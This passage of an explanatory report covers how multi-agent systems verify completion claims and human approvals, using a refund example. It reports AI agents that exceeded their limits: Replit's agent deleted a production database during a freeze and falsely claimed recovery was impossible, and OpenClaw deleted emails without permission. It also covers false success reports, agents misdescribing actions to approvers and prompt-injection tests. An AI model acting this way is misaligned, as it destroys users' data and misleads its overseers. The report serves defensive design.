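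This result is unsurprising, because an aggregator with only the worker's report had little reason to disagree. In the next test, the aggregators also received the source record, and their error rate fell to zero, although the workers were still wrong as often as before.

In a smaller test, a verifier that required the worker to quote the original record reduced errors from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40. A verifier given only a warning that the data might be unreliable did about as well, with 1 in 40. But these figures count only errors that got through. Hu's monitors and Zhan and colleagues' agents also rejected many legitimate actions when given general warnings.

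Repetition can make a false claim spread further. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of a single falsehood, which can be a false statement about a tool's output. In each round, every upstream agent that repeats it has an independent chance β of getting the next agent to rely on it. If k agents repeat the claim, the chance that the next agent adopts it in that round is

1 − (1 − β)^k

If β is 0.3, the claim "refund issued" has a 30% chance of being adopted when one agent reports it and a 66% chance when three do, even if two of them merely copied the first.

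*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines those measurements along the workflow to predict the effect on the whole system. The prediction depends on where the error starts, which agents communicate, and which agent's output the system uses. For example, a returns agent's mistake can affect the payment, but does no harm if it appears only in a report that nobody uses.

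### Skipping a step or repeating one

If the supervisor wrongly reports that the refund is paid, the payments agent does nothing and the customer waits. If the refund went through but nobody reported it, the agent may send another $2,400.

Experiments with simulated robots and similar agents show that models can wrongly conclude that they succeeded or fail to recognize that they have finished. *From Language to Action* (2026) found that language models controlling a robot sometimes judged a task successful when the simulator showed that it had failed. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a model called InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs but didn't report completion in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four runs. Moving around after finishing is usually harmless, but a payments agent that doesn't recognize a finished payment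 may pay again.

How an agent should respond to a doubtful "done" depends on whether it is worse to skip a step that wasn't done or to repeat one that was. If 12% of reports that a refund is paid are false, as in the retail estimate, an agent that believes them all leaves 12 customers in 100 unpaid, and most of those will probably complain. If it ignores the reports and issues every refund again, it pays the other 88 twice. Repeating a backup takes some time and storage, but if the backup is skipped, the company may lose its data. An agent that can check whether the step was done can avoid both mistakes.

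### "Backup complete"

In another invented example, a storage agent manages a company's order database, which takes up 400 GB on an expensive server. A backup agent reports "backup complete", and the storage agent must decide whether to delete the original. It should run the following checks itself, because asking the backup agent again would only produce another report.

| What the storage agent checks | What a good result rules out | What could still be wrong |
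|---|---|---|
| Existence: the storage service lists the backup, in an account separate from the original | The backup agent never saved a copy, or someone has since deleted it | The file may be empty or contain another database |
| Size: the backup is about as large as earlier ones of the same database | The file is empty, or the copy stopped halfway | The file may be unreadable |
| Time: copying began after the last change to the original, and has finished | The report refers to an old backup or one still in progress | The data may be damaged |
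| Trial restore: the backup opens in a separate database, with the same tables, row counts and sample orders | The backup is unreadable, lacks tables or needs a lost encryption key | Someone may delete the backup later |

The agent should compare the backup's size with that of earlier backups, because compression could reduce 400 GB to 118 GB without losing any data. It should also compare the time copying began with the time of the last order. If copying began at 2:00 and the last order arrived at 9:40, the backup can restore perfectly and still lack more than seven hours of orders. The company has to stop new orders from reaching the old database before it makes the final copy.

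The backup also needs to survive the deletion of the original. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder who posts as lifeof_jer reported that a coding agent deleted his company's database and all its volume-level backups with a single request to the hosting provider. A check a minute earlier could have found those backups in place. The storage agent therefore has to find out what its delete command would remove, and confirm immediately before deletion that the tested backup still exists.

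### Replit's agent and the recovery it called impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. SaaStr reports that the agent kept changing code during a freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It then deleted the production database, which contained 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin's team hadn't realized that the preview version used the same database. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* also reports that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time.

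LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's July 18 posts about what followed. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked.

The agent had therefore overstated the damage it had caused. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have skipped the one step that could restore the data and probably spent days rebuilding it. He later told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

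Lemkin called the statement a lie, but missing information could also explain it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on July 20 that backups existed and that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents. The Stack quotes a public Replit guide that already said rollback covered database changes. Either way, the agent could have looked for a saved checkpoint before declaring recovery impossible.

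The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Accounts also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin did it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both agree that the data was recovered, but an AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", so an agent that relied on that entry would get the outcome wrong.

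The correct recovery method has changed since the 2025 reports. Replit's *Data recovery* now directs users to restore a development database from a checkpoint and a production database to an earlier point in time. An agent that learned from those reports that "rollback works" could restore the wrong database and report success. It should read the current documentation, restore the data and count the records.

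### Read-back, postconditions and idempotency keys

*Read-back* means querying the system of record after an action to see what changed. A *postcondition* is a statement that must be true afterward, such as "the ledger shows exactly one refund on order 4417, for $2,400, with the status settled". The harness can run the query and compare the result with the postcondition, so the decision doesn't depend on the agent's closing message. This addresses missing verification, one of the failures Cemri and colleagues catalogue.

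Having a second model read the transcript is a poor way to check whether an agent finished its task. Advani gave five models transcripts of runs in which the agent had either succeeded or falsely claimed success, and asked whether it had completed the task. In the best setup, the judge had a 64% chance of rating a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages misled the judges. They did no better overall when they also received the exact task specification.

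A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than the judges. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and a company would need new examples to use it for a different kind of work. The classifier can help staff choose which runs to inspect, but they still need to check the payment ledger to find out whether a refund went through.

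Read-back fails if the record is out of date. Suppose the payments agent sends the refund and the connection drops before the reply arrives. Five seconds after sending it, the agent checks a status page that updates once a minute, finds no refund and pays again. The harness should query the main ledger where possible, and treat "not found" on a delayed copy as "unknown".

Checking a record also fails if another agent wrote it. The order database may show "refunded" because the returns agent changed that field when it *requested* the refund. To confirm the refund, the payments agent needs an entry that the payment provider created after moving the money, or a message with proof that software can check.

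An agent can get an accurate result from a check that doesn't test what it needs to know. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives the example of an employee, Emily, who needs to see a dashboard. She may have a permission entry but still be blocked by a missing license. If the agent tests the dashboard with its own account, it learns only that its own account can open it. It has to query the application for what Emily's account can do, and report her access as unverified if it can't find out.

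Postconditions have a similar weakness, because software tests only what somebody wrote down. "A refund exists on order 4417" would pass if someone had refunded $240 last month. An agent that writes its own postcondition may choose one that its work already meets, so the company should write the important ones in advance. Some postconditions need to be tested again later, since a refund that settled on Monday can be returned on Wednesday.

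An *idempotency key* is an identifier attached to a request so that repeating the request is harmless. If the payments agent sends the $2,400 refund with the key "refund-4417-1" and loses the connection, it can resend the request with the same key. The payment system recognizes the key and returns the original result instead of paying again. This also prevents a second payment if the agent retries because a delayed status page doesn't show the refund yet.

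This works only if every retry uses the same key. A model that makes up a new key each time, or loses the old one when the harness condenses its context, can still pay twice, and so can two agents using different keys for the same refund. The harness should create the key from the order and the approved refund, store it outside the context window before the first attempt, and reuse it for every retry. The payment system should also reject a request that reuses a key with a different amount, and keep old keys for at least as long as an agent might retry.

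An idempotency key doesn't prove the action succeeded. If the first answer was "received", a retry may return "received" again even though the bank has since rejected the payment, so the agent still needs to check the ledger. Biometric Update recommends testing retries before launch by simulating a timeout after the system has saved a request but before the agent gets the reply. When the agent resends the request, the system should still contain exactly one copy of it.

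## What does a human approval cover, and when does it lapse?

Suppose the payments agent finds the finance manager's approval of order 4417 in the approval log. The approval is genuine, and the manager had the authority to give it. Before paying, the agent must still work out whether the approval covers this payment.

### Goals, plans and exact effects

A person who tells an agent to "settle the complaint on order 4417" has approved a goal. The agent may choose how to reach it, but only among actions it already had permission to take. A person who says "inspect the goods, refund the customer, then close the ticket" has approved a plan, which rules out paying before the inspection but doesn't fix an amount or an account. An approval of an exact effect fixes both: "Refund $2,400 on order 4417 to the card that paid for it, once, by Friday at 5 p.m., provided the inspection found nothing missing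 and nobody has refunded the order already."

UT Austin's slides on authorization recommend approving an action's exact effects, and warn that "Approve deployment" is not enough. Their example is a request to publish a makeup quiz. The request names the course, the quiz, the one student who may take it, the opening and closing times, and a *hash* of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. It also lists as preconditions that the student has made no attempts and that the quiz isn't published yet.

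Preconditions matter because the same call can have different effects on different days, a problem that *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls *stale consent*. Suppose the manager approves "refund the customer's default payment method" on Monday, when the default is a credit card, and on Tuesday someone changes the default to a bank account. The call is the same, but the money now goes to an account the manager never saw.

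*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system in which each approval permits one action, and only while the facts the approver relied on still hold. If a manager approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer permits the payment. A very strict version of this rule would also cancel approvals over harmless changes, such as a customer correcting a phone number, so the company has to decide which facts each approval depends on. For the refund, these are probably the inspection result, the destination account, the payment ledger and any fraud warning on the customer.

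The agent should check those facts when it pays, even if it already checked them when the approval arrived. Another agent could pay the same refund in the few seconds between. Ideally the payment system checks the conditions and moves the money in a single operation, so nothing can change in between.

### The same refund with one detail changed

Say the manager approved $2,400 for order 4417, to the card that paid for it, and the approval says nothing more.

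Suppose a manager approves a refund of $2,400, and the customer also wants $35 for return shipping. A refund of $2,435 may be fair, but the manager hasn't approved it. A refund of $2,300, after a deduction for a missing cable, is covered if $2,400 was a maximum, but not if the manager had agreed to the full price to end a dispute. Approval forms should therefore state whether an amount is exact or a limit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes interfaces that let a person approve, edit or reject a request. If the manager edits the amount to $2,300, the approval covers $2,300 and the original request is no longer valid.

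The approval doesn't cover payment to another account, even if the amount and the customer are the same. The customer may write that the card has expired and ask for a bank transfer, but a thief would make exactly the same request. Under European payment rules, the code that a human payer enters is similarly tied to the amount and the payee, and a change to either makes it invalid.

A week after a manager approves a refund, the wording of the approval is the same, but the customer's bank may have reversed the original charge. A refund would then pay the customer twice. Rechecking the approval's conditions catches this if somebody listed a reversed charge among them. An expiry date also protects against changes that nobody listed, but it sometimes means asking the manager again when nothing has changed.

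A supervisor may give an approved refund to a second payments agent because the first is busy. If the approval names only the refund, either agent could use it, and the payment system has to ensure that they don't both do so. If the approval names the first agent, the second needs its own approval or a valid way to receive the first agent's authority.

### When the approved action and the executed action differ

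A harness that asks for approval doesn't necessarily enforce these distinctions. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested how often Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went beyond an approval. The tasks were harmless and no attacker was involved, but Wang set up each environment so that a mismatch could occur. There were six classes:

- *Scope*: a command fits an approved pattern, but running it reaches data that the pattern doesn't name.
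- *Argument*: the agent runs the approved command, but something already configured around it widens the effect.
- *Temporal*: the agent uses an approval from one session in a later session.
- *Tool*: a different tool or program does the work.
- *Delegation*: a subagent uses an approval that a person gave to the main agent.
- *Semantic*: the description shown to the approver doesn't disclose what the action touches.

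Wang then designed an *approval token*. When a person grants permission, software uses a secret key to compute a code from seven fields: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the permitted scope and the expiry time. Before each later action, the software recomputes the code from the action's details and refuses the action if no valid token matches.

Wang tested the token by applying this check to the tool calls recorded in 118 runs. The table shows how many runs had a mismatch.

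| Class | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Temporal | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tool: switch to another tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Tool: same name, different program | 20 of 20 | not tested |
| Delegation | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Semantic | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token stopped every delegation and temporal mismatch because the agent or the session differed from the one in the token. It had no effect on scope mismatches, and the result for argument mismatches changed by only one run, which could be chance. In nearly all of the scope and argument runs, the agent sent exactly what the person had approved, so every field matched. The mismatch arose afterwards, in what the computer did when it ran the command.

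A refund could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the payment platform has a setting that adds a $50 goodwill credit to every refund. The payments agent requests $2,400 as approved, the token matches, and the customer receives $2,450. Checking whether the setting has changed since the approval wouldn't help, because it was already on. The company would have to work out the full effect before asking the manager. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* proposes dry runs of risky actions, which could show the manager the $2,450 total here.

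The high rates depend on Wang's definition of a mismatch. Wang assumed that an approval covers only the session and the agent present when the person gave it, unless the settings explicitly extend it. Claude Code's settings don't specify this scope, and some users may expect a subagent to inherit their permission. The temporal result is also weaker than it looks, because Wang wrote the "earlier" approval into the settings by hand and used a placeholder for the earlier session.

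The token blocked the action in all six further live runs, three for delegation and three for the temporal case. None of the runs finished its task, so they don't show whether the token can let a legitimate handover through. The study is a working draft that covers one harness.

### Tying an approval to one action

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two requirements for an approval to protect against a compromised agent. The agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. They audited ten software packages for building agents, some of which have more than one approval mechanism. Of the eight mechanisms they could assess against the second requirement, three met it and one partly did. In the other four, someone able to resume the paused run, or code that ran after the approval, could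 change what the agent executed.

Approvals were often reusable too. Five mechanisms recorded an approval's use only in the run's saved state, so restoring an earlier state allowed the approved action to execute again. This can happen without an attacker, because a harness may restore a saved state after a crash. For a refund, an idempotency key would prevent the second payment.

Kodathala and colleagues then built a reference system, ASU. Every tool call goes to a *gateway*, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control. The gateway does the following:

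1. It converts the call into a standard description of its effect, including every argument and recipient.
2. It computes a hash of that description and stores both.
3. It shows the approver a card generated from the description.
4. The approver's phone signs a message that contains the hash.
5. The gateway runs the stored action once. If the agent sends different arguments when it returns, nothing runs.

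In scripted attacks with a simulated approver, Kodathala and colleagues tried changing the arguments after approval, reusing an approval, using a standing permission for a new recipient, and swapping the file that a name referred to. All four attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered only a run or session, but none ever succeeded against ASU.

Even when each approval covers one exact action, an agent's actions can add up to something the manager wouldn't permit. If refunds above $1,000 need approval, an agent could send three of $800. Kodathala and colleagues found that split payments always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total and never succeeded when it had one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes less obvious combinations, in which actions that are each acceptable alone together complete something the user has ruled out.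 Its system shows the approver what the pending action would complete, given the earlier steps, and its monitor sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects that went through.

### The approver has upstream text too

The finance manager hasn't been to the warehouse and may see only the supervisor's sentence on the approval screen: "goods returned, $2,400 due to the customer". If the manager approves the payment on that basis, the payments agent may treat the approval as confirmation that the goods came back, although the manager had no more evidence than the agent did.

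The screen can also misdescribe the action itself. In many coding tools, the agent writes the text that asks for approval, so a compromised agent can describe one action and run another. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, defines *consent integrity* by four conditions:

1. Trusted software produces the description from the real action, without relying on the agent's account of it.
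2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or what the action will destroy.
3. The agent can't alter the screen or answer for the person.
4. Nothing except the described action can run under the approval.

The idea comes from digital signatures, where the screen must show the signer exactly what the signature covers. It is harder to apply to agents because the real action may be an obscure command, which software has to translate before a person can judge it.

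Weng tested a prototype on 1,330 documented ways to abuse ordinary command-line programs. It flagged 90% and let the rest pass without requesting approval. It identified a specific danger in only 405 cases, about 30%. In another 792, the approver saw only a warning that the prototype could not inspect the command. The same warning appeared for 87% of 28,798 examples of normal commands. Trusting more programs would reduce these warnings but let more abuses through, since every abuse that passed used a program on the trusted list.

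A refund is much easier to translate than a computer command, because the amount, order and account are separate fields. Payment systems should therefore be able to meet the second condition better than Weng's prototype did. The prototype assumes, but doesn't include, a screen that the agent can't tamper with. Weng also leaves open whether people understand a description when it is accurate.

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the source of the text an approver reads affects approval decisions. In one example, a user asked an agent to email a report to a boss, and the agent added a hidden recipient. The researchers showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the gateway's card, which listed both recipients.

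Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% based on the agent's description and 98% based on the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests based on the card, and none based on the description. In 88 of those 103 refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the researchers' examples contained in place of a real message. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

An accurate card helps only if the approver uses it. In a larger set of attacks where the agent lied about its action, a simulated approver that compared the card with the task cut the attackers' success rate from 54% to 3%. A simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation, also shown on the card, let 54% of attacks through either way. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The study had no human participants, and the simulated approver that checked everything was more careful than any real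 person.

These cards also can't show whether the *reason* for an action is true. A card can correctly show that $2,400 will go to a certain account even if the returned box is empty. To check the return, the manager needs a link to the warehouse entry or the inspection report. Without one, the approval still gives permission, but the payments agent shouldn't treat it as evidence that the goods are back.

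### How carefully people approve

The manager may not read even a good screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced one prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command, which wouldn't run whatever the tester answered.

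The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*, meaning that people who get many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

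Anthropic used this study to justify making auto mode the default. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same test. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A finance manager who is responsible for the company's money may read requests more carefully, especially with five a day instead of fifty an hour. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

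Still, an agent should give an approval less weight as evidence because of this result. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 refund requests are wrong and the manager catches 13.6% of them. About nine wrong refunds would go out with a genuine approval. They would be authorized, and the payments agent would have broken no rule by paying them, but the approval would be weak evidence that the customers were owed the money.

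People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of single actions. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger, but either way they must have considered the plan. A company could ask the manager to review the plan for a group of refunds and have software check that each payment matches the approved order, amount and account.

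Frequent prompts also lead people to grant broad permissions. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

ASU also has a middle option, which lets an approver allow similar actions with a fixed recipient and a cap on the amount. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, when the approver read the important parts of the card, this option reduced the success rate of attempts to redirect a permission, from 20% to zero. When the approver sometimes clicked without reading, the success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless click covered several later actions.

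### Withdrawing an approval

Suppose the manager learns on Wednesday that the returned box was empty and withdraws the approval. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a withdrawal partway through a delegated workflow may not reach every agent involved, though it gives no measurements. This could happen if the manager tells the supervisor after the supervisor has already passed the refund to a subagent with its own context window. Unless the harness delivers the message or stops the subagent, the subagent keeps acting on the approval it received on Monday.

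Compaction can also remove the limit on an agent's permission by dropping the instruction "wait for my approval" but keeping the task. In *Governance Decay*, agents often broke policies that compaction had removed.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described a case in which both problems may have played a part. She had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to help manage a small test inbox, and it worked well for weeks. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the event more cautiously, as an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

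Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction", in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This fits the experiments well, but it is her own diagnosis, and she didn't consider it complete. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

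The failed stop commands are harder to explain. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes Yue as saying she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. The commands may not have arrived while the agent was working, or the agent may have received them and continued. Because it isn't clear which happened, or whether a subagent was involved, the case is weak evidence for the delegation problem.

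Yue had never approved the deletions, so no approval lapsed. The requirement to ask her first failed, and it apparently existed only as a sentence in the agent's context. If the harness had held every delete command until she confirmed it, losing that sentence wouldn't have mattered. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, weeks of success with it couldn't have revealed the problem.

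For the refund, the manager should be able to withdraw the approval in the approval application, and the payment system should check the approval's status immediately before paying. The withdrawal then works even if the supervisor doesn't pass on the message or the payments agent forgets it. An expiry date limits the harm if the withdrawal gets lost. Once the customer has received the $2,400, withdrawing the approval can't stop the payment, and the company has to ask for the money back.

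## How can an agent check an approval that reaches it through others?

Suppose the finance manager approved the exact refund that the payments agent is about to issue on order 4417, and hasn't withdrawn the approval. The agent still has only the supervisor's statement to go on, so before paying, it needs grounds for believing that the statement matches the manager's decision. A logic from the early 1990s sets out what those grounds must include, and several recent systems try to provide them.

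### The logic of "says"

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops a logic for deciding whether a computer should grant a request that arrives through other computers. Its basic statement is "A says s", where A is a *principal*, which can be a person, a program or a cryptographic key, and s is a claim or a command. To conclude from this statement that s is true or permitted, the computer also needs the premise "A controls s", which is short for "if A says s, then s".

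Let *refund* stand for "the $2,400 refund on order 4417 may go ahead". The payments agent can reach it in five lines:

1. Supervisor says (Manager says *refund*). This is the message the agent received.
2. Supervisor controls (Manager says *refund*). The agent trusts the supervisor to report this decision correctly.
3. Manager says *refund*. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. Manager controls *refund*. Company policy lets the manager approve refunds of this size.
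5. *Refund*. This follows from lines 3 and 4.

The agent needs the premise in line 2 to infer anything beyond line 1. If it pays based on the supervisor's sentence alone, it has assumed that premise, even if nobody at the company decided to rely on the supervisor for this.

The premise covers one report about one refund. The logic also has a broader relation, *speaks for*, which Lampson, Abadi and colleagues used to build a working system in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*. If the supervisor speaks for the manager, anything the supervisor says counts as if the manager had said it, so the supervisor could approve refunds the manager had never seen. As a middle option, a company can count only the supervisor's quotations of the manager, but then all of them count, including those about other matters, such as an employee's pay rise.

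The manager can appoint a representative by saying so. In the lecture slides *Calculi for Access Control*, Abadi calls this rule the *hand-off axiom*: if A says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. But the payments agent has to learn of the appointment from the manager or from company policy. If the supervisor reports its own appointment, the agent can rely on that report only if it already knows that the supervisor speaks for the manager.

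A longer chain requires more assumptions. If the message passes through a scheduling agent, the payments agent has to trust the scheduling agent about what the supervisor said, and trust the supervisor about what the manager said.

The logic also separates permission from fact. Suppose the manager says "refund the customer, and the goods are back". The logic permits the refund because the manager controls it, but the return of the goods remains only the manager's claim, since the manager doesn't control whether a parcel is in the warehouse. In one of Abadi's examples with the same structure, a representative endorses deleting two files on behalf of someone with authority over only one, and the logic permits only that deletion.

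Abadi and colleagues left out timestamps, lifetimes and replayed messages. The five lines therefore still lead to *refund* if the approval has expired or another agent has already used it, so a practical system has to check for both.

### Looking up the approval

The payments agent can query the approval application directly instead of relying on the supervisor. Line 1 then becomes "Application says (Manager says *refund*)", and the agent has to trust the application to report the manager's decisions. That trust is usually easier to justify, because the application made the manager log in and recorded the answer itself. The number of agents that handled the supervisor's message also no longer matters.

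The harness should search by order number, because a link supplied by the supervisor might lead to a genuine approval of a different refund. The harness then compares the amount, account and status in the record with the payment it is about to make. This works only if the supervisor and its subagents can't write to the application's records.

One experiment suggests that agents make good use of an authoritative record when they are shown one. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tool refused 257 requests that lacked a valid proof of authorization. The researchers then showed the models the authoritative record, and all 257 responses chose a safe way to continue the task. The refusal itself may explain part of this result, and the models did not have to decide to look up the record.

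A lookup isn't always possible. The payments agent may belong to another company, or the application may be offline. The approval then has to travel with the request in a form the agent can check.

### Tokens that can only narrow

A *capability token* is an unforgeable digital credential that allows its holder to take a stated set of actions. Many tokens rely on a digital signature, which is a code the issuer computes from the token's text using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the issuer signed exactly that text.

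*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts two programs between agents and their tools. When an agent proposes a tool call, a policy engine compares it with the company's rules and, if they allow it, issues a token. A gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. The token lists the agent, the session, the action, the resource, the declared purpose, the expiry time and the number of calls allowed. In the example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

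An agent can pass authority to another agent by signing a new token. The new token must have the same action and resource, no more calls and no later expiry. Each token also limits how many more times agents can pass it on, and that number must fall at every step. When the last holder uses its token, the gateway works back to the start of the chain:

1. It checks the signature of the agent that passed the token on.
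2. It compares the token with a saved copy of the previous holder's limits, and rejects it if any limit is wider.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the token.
4. It repeats these checks for each earlier holder, until it reaches the original token and verifies the policy engine's signature.

Each time an agent uses a token, the gateway checks again that every token in the chain is valid, so a withdrawal takes effect even if nobody tells the subagent. Suppose the supervisor has a token for three refund calls until 5 p.m. and gives the payments agent a token for one call until 4 p.m. If someone revokes the supervisor's token at 3 p.m., the payments agent's token stops working too.

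But AgentCap doesn't fully solve the refund problem. Its budget limits the number of calls, not dollars, and its tokens have no field for the amount. A policy can make the engine reject a protected argument, such as the recipient, if its value comes only from untrusted text. That would block a bank account number planted in a customer's email, but it wouldn't check the $2,400 against what the manager approved. The chain also starts with the policy engine rather than a person, so a valid chain shows only that company rules let the supervisor request refunds. The company would have to add the manager's approval as a separate condition.

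Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap mainly against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. They used two existing benchmarks, with 949 and 1,054 attacked cases.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
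| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks used tool-call arguments the policy didn't protect, or text from fields it hadn't labeled as untrusted. In others, the attacker only wanted the agent to write something, which a check on tool calls can't stop. The results also depend on good policies. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the list of user tasks, and froze them before the test, but a company rarely knows its agents' future tasks that well.

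In a much smaller test of delegation, the gateway rejected all nine attempts to widen passed-on authority or reuse it in another session. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds. The guarantee assumes that the policy engine, gateway and keys are secure, and that agents have no other route to the tools.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) say the system should stay secure even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. In their design, agents can't pass tokens on by themselves. A *broker* exchanges the sender's token for a narrower, short-lived one that only the receiving agent can use. The broker also checks every tool call.

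The broker withstood 11 kinds of attack and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. The second result mainly rules out programming mistakes, since a random guess at a cryptographic code almost never succeeds. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked subagent with an ordinary shared credential could reach all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker's tokens, it could reach only the actions its task required, an average of 1.5. The size of this gap depends on the size of the environment the researchers built, but the limit would hold in a larger one. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

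A stolen token did work in one boundary test, where the thief could also present the victim's identity, so the design depends on reliable identification of each agent. The tests did not involve a language model. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

A company's existing agent framework may not include such limits. Dantuluri and Sundi ran one popular framework, LangGraph, and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three restricted what a hijacked agent could do with its tools.

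### What the OAuth standards contribute

OAuth is a family of standards that let a program use someone's account with a token instead of a password. Two of its extensions are useful for approvals that pass through several agents.

With *OAuth Token Exchange*, a program trades one token for another to use with the next service, and the new token records who is acting on whose behalf. The payments agent's token could record that it acts for the supervisor, which acts for the manager. In Dantuluri and Sundi's reading, the standard provides this traceable chain and short token lifetimes, but only partly supports narrowing a token's permissions. It also doesn't tie a token to its holder, so companies need other standards for that.

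*Rich Authorization Requests* defines a format for detailed permission requests. An ordinary OAuth request might ask for "payments", while a detailed one can specify $2,400, order 4417 and the original card. The company's authorization server still has to show these details to the manager and refuse anything that goes beyond them.

The two extensions work well together because one records who acts for whom and the other specifies what they may do. The resulting token can carry the manager's permission, but it contains no evidence that the goods came back.

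### Messages that carry their evidence

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes *proof-carrying messages*, which attach evidence to claims about events, such as "the tests passed" or "the manager approved". Someone other than the sending agent must have recorded that evidence.

An agent's tool calls go through a *signer*, a service that the agent can't control. The signer records each call in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the records that support its claims, and the signer signs the whole message. The receiver's software rates each claim *proven*, *unproven* or *failed* without contacting anyone.

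This checking takes little computation because of how the log is structured. The log combines the hashes of its records in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one hash represents the entire log. To prove that a record belongs to the log, the sender needs only the hashes along one path, which is about 20 hashes for a log of a million records.

The agent's report on its own work can never make a claim *proven*. The necessary record can come only from a separate program that ran the tool, a network monitor or an authenticated person. This applies Romanchuk and Bondar's distinction between observers and generators.

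Approvals are harder to check than they look because agents name their own calls. An agent could name a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", have a person approve it, and then cite that approval for a refund. An early draft of the protocol accepted this. The current version requires three linked records of what the agent wanted to do, what the signer asked the person, and how the person answered. A receiver can also require that the approval cover the present request. Ghosh added that rule after the software accepted a $5 approval for a $50 request.

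To test the protocol, Ghosh generated 926 messages from real test runs, file changes, web requests and simulated approvals. Of these, 712 contained lies. The table compares the protocol with other designs, which Ghosh modelled from their specifications.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 712 |
| The sender's signature, with protection against resent messages | 682 |
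| Receipts showing that records are in a public-style log | 550 |
| Signed payment mandates, which state what a person authorized | 504 |
| Signature, receipts and mandates together | 365 |
| Proof-carrying messages | 10 |

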